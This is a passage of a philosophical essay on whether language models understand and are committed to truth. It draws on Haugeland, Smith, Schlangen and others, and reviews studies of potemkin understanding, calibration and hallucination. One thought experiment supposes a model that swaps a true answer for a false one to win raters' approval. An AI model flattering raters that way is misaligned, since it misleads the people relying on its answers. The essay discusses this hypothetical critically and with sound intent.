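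This account lets us credit a model with understanding one thing but not another. It also fits Queloz and Beckmann's view of the doctor's case, that good and bad mechanisms operate side by side. But the mechanisms show less than the word "understanding" may suggest. *Map Users and Mapmakers* accepts that the Othello network uses a model of the board, but points out that this does not show whether the network could work out the rules of another game from examples. Beckmann and Queloz likewise distinguish understanding fixed by training from the ability to find a new principle for a new problem.

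### Competence without answerability

Someone who thinks understanding requires answerability can accept these results and still say that the Othello network does not understand Othello. Its record of the board makes it competent, and perhaps its states can be wrong about squares. But a heart that stops pumping also fails in its function, and we don't think it has broken a standard it held itself to. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly say they do not credit models with any conception of truth or falsity.

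Beckmann and Queloz mention a more lenient view, on which a system can misapply a concept as long as people can assess its use of that concept. That condition is too weak to answer this objection, since people can also judge a thermometer's reading to be wrong.

The Othello network's activations contain signs that a move has broken the rules. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes that separated legal moves from illegal ones and identified which rule a move had broken. They then tried a method that needed no labelled examples, based on how far the activations shift from one move to the next. It ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding a tool for separating features raised this to about 75 per cent.

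The researchers, not the network, read these signs and count the moves as violations. The network's 60 words are all names of squares, so it cannot take back a move, and it predicts the next move after an illegal one as it would after any other. An engineer could connect Cao and colleagues' detector to the network and make the network choose again whenever the detector flagged a move. This would give it a simple form of self-correction, but the engineer would have decided what counted as a mistake. Training worked similarly, with a separate program making the corrections until training ended.

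## Haugeland's argument that computers do not care about being wrong

Turing would readily have said that the Othello network makes mistakes. In 1950 he discussed the complaint that machines can never be wrong, and blamed it on a confusion between "errors of functioning" and "errors of conclusion". A machine makes an error of functioning when a mechanical or electrical fault stops it from working as designed. It makes an error of conclusion when it produces a false statement, even if every part works perfectly. Turing gave the example of a machine that did nothing but type "0 = 1". A more useful machine might draw general conclusions from past cases, as scientists do, and would still sometimes reach a false one.

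The distinction fits language models well. A faulty chip that garbles an answer causes an error of functioning, while a model that falsely writes that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, though every calculation went as it should, makes an error of conclusion. But Turing added that errors of conclusion arise only "when some meaning is attached to the output signals", and he did not say who has to attach it. If readers can do so, machines can be mistaken, and so can the greenhouse thermometer. The American philosopher John Haugeland thought this was not enough for understanding, and that a system could understand something only if getting it right mattered to the system itself.

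### What a reader brings to a text

Haugeland's essay "Understanding Natural Language" appeared in 1979, when AI programs followed hand-written rules. It contains his best-known remark, that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". In *Haugeland's understanding* (*Continental Philosophy Review*, 2025), Lemelin rereads the essay with language models in mind.

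Haugeland argued that people can make sense of a sentence or an action only as part of a larger whole, and he described several such wholes. The simplest is a consistent pattern of behaviour. To show that a strange box plays chess, someone has to identify its inputs and outputs, find a reliable way of reading the outputs as moves, and let a sceptic play against it. An output counts as a queen move only if the earlier outputs were also sensible moves.

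Readers also need common sense. In "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", the grammar allows "it" to mean the bathtub, but anyone who knows about raincoats will ignore this possibility. Longer texts require a sense of the whole situation. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of course notes, gives Haugeland's example of Khoja, who sees the moon at the bottom of a well and decides to rescue it. His hook catches on a rock, then comes loose, and he falls on his back. He sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having put it back. The story never mentions a reflection, so readers have to infer that Khoja saw one in the well.

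Finally, Haugeland thought that a reader must care about who she is. He argued that only someone with a sense of her own life as a whole can care about folly, guilt or self-respect, and concluded that "only such a being can read". A computer might work out that Khoja was wrong about the moon, but it has no pride to lose and has never made a fool of itself.

Lemelin accepts that language models now do everything on this list except care. When asked about the raincoat, ChatGPT replied that a wet bathtub would not explain why someone had left the coat there. The researchers behind the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test built on ambiguous pronouns like this one, acknowledge that language models have overcome it.

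If Haugeland is right that only a being that cares can read, a system that doesn't care should misread stories about pride and folly. But Lemelin grants that models meet the interpretive challenges in the essay, so either the models care or a system can interpret such stories competently without caring.

Lemelin replies by distinguishing "additive" from "transformative" accounts of understanding, terms adapted from the philosopher Matthew Boyle. On an additive account, a person and a model share an ability to interpret text, and the person also has the capacity to care. On a transformative account, caring changes the ability itself, so the two do different things even when their answers match. Lemelin rejects the idea that people and models both understand but in different ways, as birds and aeroplanes are often said to fly in different ways.

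This protects Haugeland's view from the counterexample, but it also means no interpretation of a text, good or bad, can be evidence for or against that view. He therefore needs a separate reason to think that caring matters, which he offered in later essays.

### Being wrong about an object

In chess, a bottle cap can serve as a rook, because what makes something a rook is how the rules let it move. If the players stopped holding each other to the rules and let any piece move anywhere, nothing on the board would be a rook. So people can be right or wrong about a rook only if somebody insists on the rules.

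Haugeland thought that scientists' objects also depend on standards, although scientists can't simply make up the results. Lemelin illustrates this with a biologist who studies cell division. As an invented example, suppose her measurements suggest that a cell divided without copying its DNA, yet both new cells have a complete set. Biologists think this is impossible, so she has to check whether she missed the copying stage or contaminated the sample. If she keeps getting the same result, she has to question her method and eventually, perhaps, what biologists believe about cells.

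A researcher who accepted every reading would not be learning about cells, because nothing could show her that she was wrong. On Haugeland's later view, thinking about an object therefore requires standards that one's claims could fail to meet, and a commitment to put things right when they fail.

He also thought this commitment was personal. If repair fails, a scientist may have to abandon the framework on which she has built her career. "Who, after all, are you, professionally, if your professional specialty dies?" he asked. Haugeland drew on Martin Heidegger, who used "care" for the way people understand themselves through the past they have inherited and the future they are working towards, rather than for a particular emotion. Care in this sense means that someone's own life is an issue for her, and that she could lose what gives it sense.

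A language model has no career to lose if it makes a false claim about cell division. Lemelin concludes that models do not understand, because without caring they have no objects to be right or wrong about. Haugeland was a little more cautious, writing in 1979 that machines lacked any personality "at present", so nothing could really matter to them. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) draws on him and Heidegger to argue that people might make computers care, given enough time.

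Haugeland's reasoning better supports the claim that understanding requires standards than the claim that it requires a self. A system that never treated any result as a problem plausibly would not be thinking about cells, but it is less clear that the system must also have something to lose. Engineers could conceivably build a machine that looked for conflicts in its results, repaired them and sometimes replaced its whole framework, without caring who it was. Haugeland would say that the repairs mattered only to the engineers. But someone who thinks the machine was wrong about cells and then corrected itself will want to know what more was required for its errors to count as errors.

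### Reckoning and judgment

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith built on Haugeland's remark in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He distinguished reckoning, which means manipulating representations, something computers already do extremely well, from judgment, which requires commitment to the world the representations are about.

Smith explained the difference in Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*. If his coffee cup seemed to jump two inches into the air, he would not believe it, because he knows that cups don't jump. He would suspect that he had blinked, that somebody had knocked the desk or that an earthquake had started, and he would try to find out what had gone wrong. A system with judgment must be able to tell how things seem from how they are, and must defer to how they are. It must also have something at stake and care about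 the truth.

Smith did not think a better internal model of the world would be enough, because no finite model contains everything that might matter. He compared relying on such a model to leaving a child in charge. After a disaster, the child may protest that it did everything it was told, but nobody could have listed every relevant instruction in advance. An adult is supposed to notice when the instructions no longer fit the situation.

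He predicted that machine learning would not produce human-level intelligence, even with faster processors, more data and better algorithms. The prediction combines a claim about what such systems could do with a claim about whether anything would matter to them. Melanie Mitchell makes both claims in her tribute to Smith, *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026). She thinks AI still can't deal reliably with situations outside its training, and that chatbots have no self for which anything is at stake.

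Better models could refute the claim about unfamiliar situations. If a model watched a video of a cup rising by itself and replied that somebody had probably edited the footage, it would be giving the kind of answer Smith wanted. A model that did this across enough strange cases would answer Mitchell's worry about reliability. Smith could still ask whether the model had deferred to reality or had only written what people usually write about such videos.

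### The argument about scale

Neither Haugeland nor Smith set out the consequence for scaling as a formal argument, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Training rewards output that meets people's standards.
2. As developers scale models up, the output fails those standards less often.
3. Meeting a standard is not the same as holding oneself to it.
4. So rising success is what we would see whether or not the models hold themselves to any standard.

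Step 1 is roughly true, although the standard varies between kinds of training, and raters sometimes reward confident mistakes. Raters may also like it when a model admits errors and apologizes. If so, training rewards the outward signs of commitment too.

The evidence mostly supports step 2. For example, larger models became better at arithmetic and at naming the colours of ordinary things. The step concerns the rate of failure, not the number. A model wrong in 5 per cent of 10,000 answers makes 500 errors, while a better model wrong in 1 per cent of a million answers makes 10,000. So people may see more mistakes as models improve, but this doesn't affect the argument.

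Step 3 is hard to deny. Someone riding a moped that can't go faster than 45 kilometres an hour will never break a limit of 50, so his perfect record doesn't show whether he respects the limit.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3 alone. A fever is not an infection, yet it is good evidence of one. As with fluency and understanding, the strength of the evidence depends on how often a system without commitment would succeed anyway. This can be written as a ratio:

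R = P(success | commitment) / P(success | no commitment)

Step 4 amounts to the claim that R is 1. That is true for the moped, because its rider will keep to the limit whether or not he cares about it. But suppose that, in a fast car on an empty road, a driver who holds herself to the limit keeps to it on 95 per cent of days, and one who doesn't care keeps to it on 30 per cent. R is then about 3.2 after one day within the limit and more than 300 after five, if what happens on one day doesn't affect the next. Five such days are strong evidence that the driver holds herself to the limit, because an indifferent driver would probably have broken it by then.

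Whether language models are more like the moped or the fast car depends on the task. If developers have trained a model on thousands of similar problems with known answers, the training explains its success and R is probably close to 1. A long, unfamiliar task leaves more room for a difference. Suppose a task has 100 steps, a system makes a mistake at 1 per cent of them, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The system will succeed about 37 per cent of the time if it corrects none of its mistakes, and about 90 per cent of the time if it corrects nine tenths of them. Rising success on long tasks might therefore be evidence that systems are correcting themselves.

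A system that never checks its work but makes a mistake at only 0.1 per cent of the steps would also succeed about 90 per cent of the time. To tell the two systems apart, someone would have to look past the score at what each does after a mistake, and Haugeland would still want to know whether the repair mattered to the system. Step 4 is therefore reasonable for familiar tasks and overall scores, but it goes too far if it means that no kind of success could be evidence.

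Like the mimicry argument, this one only removes a reason to believe that models have commitment. Sceptics still need a reason to think that models lack it, such as Haugeland's claim that nothing is at stake for models.

### Taking part in norms

In *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022), the computational linguist David Schlangen distinguishes "norm conformance", acting in line with a standard, from "norm participation", treating the standard as a reason that people can offer, ask for and challenge. People can do both, and Schlangen uses the distinction to explain what accurate models still lack.

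Suppose someone glimpses Schlangen's oversized tabby cat, Tibby, and says, "There is a tiger." She has committed herself to there being a tiger, and therefore a mammal. If a friend objects that tigers are much bigger, she ought to withdraw the claim or defend it. She could also question the standard by asking who decided what counts as a tiger. A program that captions photographs can learn to produce "there is a tiger" when it should, but Schlangen says such systems have learned only to conform.

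Schlangen considers the objection that a sufficiently accurate system would never need correcting, so its conformance to norms would look just like participation in them. He replies that this assumes there is a single correct set of norms and that the training data contains it. There is probably no such set for a word like "weed". In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, although biologically they fit better under "fruit". A model can be accurate by either standard, but its accuracy doesn't settle which standard people should adopt. Disputes and misunderstandings are also common. Schlangen cites a study of several languages in which people tried to repair some problem in a conversation about once every 1.4 minutes.

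This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks accuracy is enough, but it doesn't show that models can't join in such disputes. A chatbot can give reasons for calling a tomato a fruit, then accept a cook's reasons for calling it a vegetable. Schlangen himself says that a system would use language more meaningfully if it kept its norms coherent, used them to explain itself and responded to correction. These are abilities, so larger models and further training could provide them.

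He also requires that a system be able to "suffer the consequences" of its commitments, which better performance doesn't obviously make possible. He argues that systems cannot do this, so the organization that deploys one must take responsibility for its commitments. *On General Language Understanding* (2023) makes a related distinction between understanding as a symptom and as a signal. A pupil's correct answer is a symptom of what is going on in her head. When a nurse says "understood" after a doctor's instructions, she is also signalling that the doctor can rely on her. Tests of language models measure the symptom, and it is unclear how far improving the symptom also improves the signal.

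Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, make accountability part of their case that models depend on meaning which people have already supplied. They define a sound answer by the condition

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Here h is a person's situation, including what she knows and wants to find out. P_AI(h) is the set of claims she reads in the model's answer, and P_human(h) is the set a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources. The answer counts as a hallucination if it contains any claim outside P_human(h).

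In one example, a customer asks the payment company Klarna's support chatbot how to write some code. The chatbot gives correct instructions, but this still counts as a failure, because the company's material supports only a reply saying that the chatbot handles Klarna's services. The same answer would have been fine from a programming assistant. Whether the chatbot was wrong depended on what the company wanted from it, and the definition doesn't refer to any standard that the chatbot itself holds.

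Floridi and colleagues contrast this with a woman called Alice who writes that snow is white. Other people can ask her to justify the claim, and she is responsible for it. A model trained on text by people like Alice inherits patterns produced by their responsible use of language, but, they write, "inheritance is not possession". That may be true of models, but the slogan doesn't prove it, because Alice also inherited her standards from parents and teachers, and they eventually became her own. Floridi and colleagues say that accountability requires genuine agency. They would need to explain what gives a growing child this agency, and why no amount of training could give it to a machine.

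### Can feedback give a model standards?

If people acquire standards through correction, perhaps models can too. Schlangen cites a finding that about half of small children's early attempts to communicate led to some sort of repair. Children start by adjusting to other people's reactions and later correct both themselves and, sometimes, their parents.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that feedback training gives a model's internal states the function of tracking facts. If they are right, a state that gets the facts wrong fails by a standard that training has built into the model, and not only by a reader's standard. Floridi and colleagues reply that any such connection to the world is parasitic on the human text the model learned from. But children learn standards from other people and still make them their own, so the origin of a model's standard can't settle whether the standard is its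 own.

A more serious difficulty is that something can have a function without being committed to it. A failing heart has the function of pumping blood, but it has no commitment to doing so. A model that held itself to the truth would presumably stick to it even when this lost it approval. Suppose that raters who believe Peano proved arithmetic incomplete mark down every answer that names Gödel. A model that has learned only to win approval will start naming Peano, whereas one that holds itself to the truth should keep naming Gödel and explain why. Even then, a sceptic may say that the model does this because developers rewarded it for standing up to mistaken users. The sceptic would be right about the cause, but parents also praise children for telling unwelcome truths, and few people think that this makes the children's honesty fake.

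Another approach is to ask how much norms can explain without any commitment on the model's part. Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, argues that the problem of connecting symbols to the world doesn't arise for language models unless we assume a questionable theory of meaning or picture the models as thinking in an inner symbolic language. In slides about this work, Gubelmann says that people following the norms of language leave regularities in text that models can pick up, which would leave no obvious limit in principle to how well models can perform.

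But Gubelmann adds that models do not understand meaning if the philosopher Robert Brandom is right that to assert something is to take on a commitment that others can challenge. Gubelmann's account therefore counts against the expectation that models will fail for lack of grounding, but it does not help show that models hold themselves to anything. It explains how a model could succeed by learning the traces of other people's commitments.

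Each new task that models master strengthens Gubelmann's claim about performance. The argument that feedback gives models standards depends more on what developers reward. Enlarging a network does not by itself give it a new standard, though a larger network might learn one more reliably from the same feedback.

### Arguments from what models lack

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think philosophers have been too quick to conclude that language models lack something. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they start from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France. They then ask what else must be true of a system that understands questions, and conclude that ChatGPT has a full set of mental states, including beliefs and desires.

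They call the sceptics' usual strategy a "game of lacks". The sceptic names something that ChatGPT is missing and concludes that it can't understand. Cappelen and Dever go through eight of these arguments, including that ChatGPT has no concept of truth and that nothing is better or worse for it. Haugeland's remark fits the same pattern:

- If a system understands, it cares about being wrong.
- Computers do not care about being wrong.
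- So computers do not understand.

A defender can deny that understanding requires caring. Or she can accept that it does and turn the argument round:

- If a system understands, it cares about being wrong.
- ChatGPT understands.
- So ChatGPT cares about being wrong.

Both arguments are valid, so the choice between them depends on whether we have better evidence that ChatGPT understands or that it doesn't care. Haugeland argued at length that understanding requires care, but he said much less to show that computers can't care. He hardly needed to in 1979, because nobody thought a program for answering questions about restaurants cared about anything. The claim that computers don't care needs more support now that systems describe their mistakes, defend some of their answers and withdraw others.

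Cappelen and Dever's starting point needs support too. "ChatGPT understands the question" is an observation only if ChatGPT's answer is good evidence of understanding, and the mimicry argument and step 4 both challenge that. An argument that starts from ChatGPT's success won't persuade someone who doubts that success shows commitment. So the game of lacks shifts some of the burden of proof to the sceptics, but it doesn't establish that language models understand.

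Cappelen and Dever also warn against two common fallacies. The first, related to the redescription fallacy, is to call a model "just" a text predictor, which is like calling a Van Gogh just pigment in oil. The second is to treat a model's mistakes as proof that it has no mind. Small children make things up and give irrelevant answers, and nobody doubts that they have minds. Haugeland's argument doesn't depend on either fallacy. He did not infer from computers' mistakes that they don't care about being wrong, and his conclusion would be the same for a computer that made none.

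As models become more capable, there are more conversations in which people find it natural to say that the system understood. This helps Cappelen and Dever's case, but it doesn't show whether understanding requires caring.

### People who don't care

Many people speak competently about things that don't matter to them. A bored guide can recite the history of a cathedral and answer questions about it while thinking about something else. If understanding requires caring about the truth, it seems to follow that she doesn't understand what she is saying.

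Haugeland's ideal of responsibility was a scientist prepared to give up an entire framework if it stopped working. Lemelin says that most people usually take the norms they live by for granted, and that Haugeland thought the same of scientists doing routine work. If understanding required caring to the degree that Haugeland's ideal scientist does, hardly anyone would understand anything.

Lemelin answers that understanding requires a capacity for responsibility, which people may have without using. The guide could start to care. If a visitor pointed out that she had been giving the wrong century for years, she might be embarrassed and look it up. This reply is sensible and explains why we would judge her differently from a recorded audio guide.

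Haugeland's argument works less well for someone who has lost the capacity to care. Brain damage might leave a man permanently indifferent to his own future, his reputation and whether he is right, but still able to read a letter from his bank, explain what it says and point out an error in it. Most people would say he understands the letter. A follower of Haugeland could insist that some trace of care must remain, or that the man's understanding depends on having cared in the past. But if having cared in the past is enough, the letter doesn't have to matter to him now, and Haugeland's requirement becomes much weaker.

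Cases like this suggest that someone can read a letter correctly without being answerable for what they say about it. These cases are about people, so they would be just as relevant if language models had never improved. But the models have now produced many competent readings, and they may never have cared about anything, which makes it harder to treat the man as a rare exception.

### What could show commitment?

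Another reply to Haugeland is to ask what difference commitment makes. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) puts the burden of proof on sceptics by asking whether there is anything we cannot do with language unless we have "real" understanding. It gets harder to answer with an example as models improve. In 2020 a sceptic could have named three-digit addition, which models can now do.

Haugeland's followers can still point to acts such as promising. A model can write "I promise", but they would say it has not promised anything, because it has nothing to lose by breaking its word. This reply is fair, but it is no longer about what models can write or work out. It also raises the question of how anyone could tell that a machine had made a real promise.

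Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that no behaviour could show that a system undertakes commitments. Undertaking a commitment means having a position in a practice where others can challenge you, penalize you and stop trusting what you say. No test of an isolated system can detect such a position, however capable the system is. On this account, better models only make people more likely to forget that all the responsibility lies with humans. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines a position of their own.

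Fenoglio's view separates commitment from what we would normally call understanding. Suppose a legislature let a crude chatbot own money and made it pay for its errors, but excluded a far better chatbot from the scheme. The crude chatbot would then have at least part of what Fenoglio requires, and the better one would have none of it, although nothing inside either had changed. Fenoglio might accept this, since the account is meant to identify who is responsible, not to measure what a system understands. But Haugeland thought that caring made a difference to the one who cares, and a change in the law doesn't obviously make anything matter to a chatbot.

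If no behaviour can count as evidence that a machine cares about being wrong, step 4 is true of scaling only because it is true of everything. A machine that spent years correcting an error nobody else had noticed, while sacrificing its other aims, would provide no more evidence than one that typed "0 = 1". That would break with Turing's polite convention, since we judge other people's commitment by what they do when being right requires sacrifice.

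Haugeland's account suggests that a committed system would notice when a result conflicted with what it took to be possible. It would look for the mistake unprompted, even if a false report would earn the same reward, and give up its assumptions if repeated repairs failed. Developers could train a system to do all of this, so a determined sceptic can always attribute the behaviour to training. But scientists also learn to behave this way through years of grades, criticism and competition for grants, and we still count some of them as caring about the truth.

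## Experiments on how models make, notice and correct mistakes

A system can correct a mistake only if some part of it can detect the mistake, whether or not the system cares about being wrong. Researchers have tested whether language models follow the rules they state and whether their confidence matches their accuracy. They have also inserted errors into models' reasoning to see whether the models correct them.

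### Right definitions, wrong examples

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94 per cent of the definitions right, but did much worse when they had to use the concepts. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

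Mancoridis and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, where the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to supply the last word of the third line of a short poem, which needed to rhyme with "out" at the end of the first. It wrote "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered that it doesn't. GPT-4o could apparently tell a rhyme from a non-rhyme, but it didn't use this ability when completing the poem.

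The study tested models on classifying, generating and editing examples of a concept. In the classification task, a model had to say whether something was an example of the concept, such as whether a Reddit post showed the sunk cost fallacy. In the generation task, it had to write an example that met certain constraints. In the editing task, it had to change an example so that it fitted the concept or stopped fitting it. The table gives the approximate percentage of failures on concepts that the model had defined correctly. Guessing would give 50 per cent in the first column.

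| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 23 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 39 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 | 38 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 38 | 35 |
| Llama 3.3 | 29 | 43 | 36 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| Overall | 28 | 40 | 40 |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification figures they published so that guessing would score 1. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reasonably objects that this makes the results harder to read. But the post also halves the figures for generating and editing, which the researchers had not doubled.

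Some of the failures may not be failures to understand the concept. In game theory, Gemini and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task, but those tasks had requirements such as a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (ones where nobody can do better unless somebody else does worse). Someone who understands Pareto optimality could easily make a mistake in building such a table. For the Reddit posts, the correct answer was the one that at least two of three psychologists gave. The models disagreed with that majority in 31 to 41 per cent of cases, and it would help to know how often the psychologists disagreed among themselves.

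### Tests made for people

Mancoridis and colleagues use these failures to challenge how people interpret exam results. An exam can include only a few of the questions someone might ask about a concept. Exams still work for people because people tend to misunderstand a concept in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake.

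The argument can be put formally. Let X be everything relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation f marks each item in X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people might have. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions S such that, for every f in F_h,

if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

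So a person who gets every question in S right must have the correct interpretation. This does not follow for a model if models can have interpretations outside F_h.

As an invented example, suppose people either understand haiku correctly or think the syllable pattern is 5-8-5. Asking whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku is enough to tell the two groups apart, so that question is a keystone. A model that accepts any poem with five syllables in the first and last lines and an odd number in the middle line will reject the 5-8-5 poem and pass. But it will also accept a 5-9-5 poem, a mistake nobody in this example would make.

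Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that tests made for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. But a test can be valid without meeting this condition. In the example, adding a question about a 5-9-5 poem would make the test valid for the model too. The argument therefore shows that a good test has to rule out the mistakes models make as well as those people make, not that no test could establish a model's understanding. Finding questions that rule out models' mistakes may be hard. When the researchers counted a model as understanding a concept only after it had also classified several examples correctly, its performance on further examples improved only modestly.

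The claim about people is also too strong. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give GPT-4o's combination of answers about the poem, but they did not test a comparison group of people on the tasks. The LessWrong post points out that students often memorize definitions they can't use. Some people also have a lasting gap of this kind. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) cites research on people with certain clinical profiles who can correctly say what someone else believes but don't use this to predict what that person will do. People's errors are therefore more varied than the argument assumes. A correct definition could still be much better evidence of understanding in a typical person than in a model.

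Tests of whether models can track other people's beliefs support that weaker claim. In a classic test, someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that actually contains popcorn, and a child has to say what the person thinks is inside. Keller and Eisenmann describe work by Tomer Ullman, who made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 often passed the original test but failed altered versions like this one, still attributing the false belief to someone who could see the popcorn. Later researchers found that many such errors disappeared when they spelled out what transparency implied. In those cases the model seems to have missed that people can see into a transparent bag, rather than lacked the idea that people can have false beliefs. A child who gave the same wrong answer would probably do so for a different reason.

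A model can also differ from people without making a mistake. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared 25 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 313 people. In one item, Mary has said that Paul will get 50 euros if he mows the lawn, he hasn't mowed it, and the question is whether he got the money. People tend to say no, because they take Mary to mean "only if". Morosi and colleagues scored "no" as correct, although it doesn't strictly follow from her promise, since Paul could have got the money for something else. Some models stuck to the strict logic, while others gave every conditional the same interpretation. Reasoning models were no closer to people than other models.

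### Do newer models have the same gap?

Mancoridis and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and the results for reasoning models were mixed. In game theory, DeepSeek-R1 misclassified about 9 per cent of examples, compared with about 24 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length before answering. But across all subjects, R1 was worse than V3 at editing.

The researchers also had models write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model, in a separate conversation, whether its own text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2 per cent. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o in another test, in which models wrote new questions about a topic, answered them and graded the answers. Its grading was wrong by its own standards about 33 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent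 for GPT-4o. In one such case, a Claude model wrote a question about how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, then marked the answer wrong.

According to the LessWrong post, it is puzzling that reasoning models did so much better on one of these tests and no better on the other. This may be partly because the tests differ in difficulty. The grading test included answers in which the model had deliberately put a subtle error, and the grader was instructed to reject any answer whose reasoning was not completely correct. A model can also be consistent and wrong, just as a person might always write haiku with eight syllables in the middle line instead of seven.

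More recent studies use different tasks, so they can't show how far the original failure rates have fallen. The most encouraging is *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), in which GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out the laws of invented worlds and made predictions from them. The researchers had worried most that a model would describe the right physics in words and then calculate with the wrong physics. This happened in none of 45 numerical predictions. Claude Opus 4.7 did make a smaller error in two of its five trials, where it stated the rules correctly but dropped or distorted one when rewriting them in a form it could apply.

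*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested smaller models on problems about where competing firms should locate. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in roughly 30 per cent of cases but acted correctly in only one of 135. GPT-5-mini did better. In one condition, it described a correct strategy in 7 of 27 cases and acted correctly in 7 of 27. The paper's text presents this as closing the gap between description and action, but its table gives a gap of 14.8 per cent, or 4 cases, for the same condition. Apparently only three of the seven correct descriptions led to correct actions, and the other four correct actions came without a correct description.

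Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, found large gaps between how often models succeed at a task and how often they explain it correctly, in both directions. When models tried to improve how a compiler turns source code into a running program, their success rate was 31 percentage points higher than their rate of correct explanations. When they chose settings for training a machine-learning system, they explained problems correctly 30 points more often than they solved them. The estimated difference between the two tasks is 61 points, with a plausible range of 33 to 91, but it is very uncertain because there were only two tasks. Chacón Sartori thinks the difference depends on whether the causes are visible. Compiled programs run faster or slower for reasons hidden in the hardware, so a model can rely on methods that usually work without finding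 out why.

People show both patterns too. A good baker may know when dough is ready but be wrong about the chemistry, and a coach may explain a dive accurately without being able to do one. A system with such gaps may still understand some things, so it is necessary to say what it understands, as Beckmann and Queloz also proposed based on models' inner workings.

### Knowing when an answer is likely to be wrong

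A model that can't avoid mistakes may still be able to give lower confidence to the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Calibration measures part of this ability. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it answers 200 questions with 90 per cent confidence and another 100 with 60 per cent confidence. If it is well calibrated, it will get about 180 of the first group and 60 of the second right. If it gets only 140 of the first group right, it is overconfident on those questions.

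Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. A model that gives each option in a four-way multiple-choice test a probability of 25 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. To be useful, a model's confidence also has to vary between answers.

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones on multiple-choice questions, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. Later training can make calibration worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

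These measurements use the probabilities a model computes. People who chat with the model see only its text, which can sound certain even when the probabilities indicate uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace such answers partly to pretraining. They compare writing true statements with judging whether a statement is true. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are true and come from the kind of text the model learned from, while the other half are random errors. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a higher probability than it would give each error by spreading its probability evenly over all the errors. Then

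err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the proportion of errors in what the model writes, and err_judge is the proportion of statements it misjudges in the test. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the proportion of the model's own output that the model accepts and the proportion of real text that it accepts.

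To see where the 2 comes from, suppose the model rejects all the errors but also rejects true statements that make up 20 per cent of real text. Half of the test consists of true statements, so the model misjudges 10 per cent of the test. If δ is zero, 20 per cent of what it writes must also consist of statements it would reject. Very few of these can be true when errors vastly outnumber truths, as with birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So nearly 20 per cent of what the model writes is false, which is about twice the share of the test it misjudges.

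Facts without a pattern are the hardest for a model to judge. It can work out how to spell an unfamiliar word from similar words, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Turing, which estimates how many facts a sample missed from the share that appeared in it only once. They expect a base model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong if 20 per cent of the birthdays in its training text appear exactly once. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, because the training text mentions each one many times.

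The inequality does not make false statements inevitable. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would never make one, but it would predict text very badly, and δ would be large. The result applies to base models that predict text well. Later training can teach a model to decline to answer.

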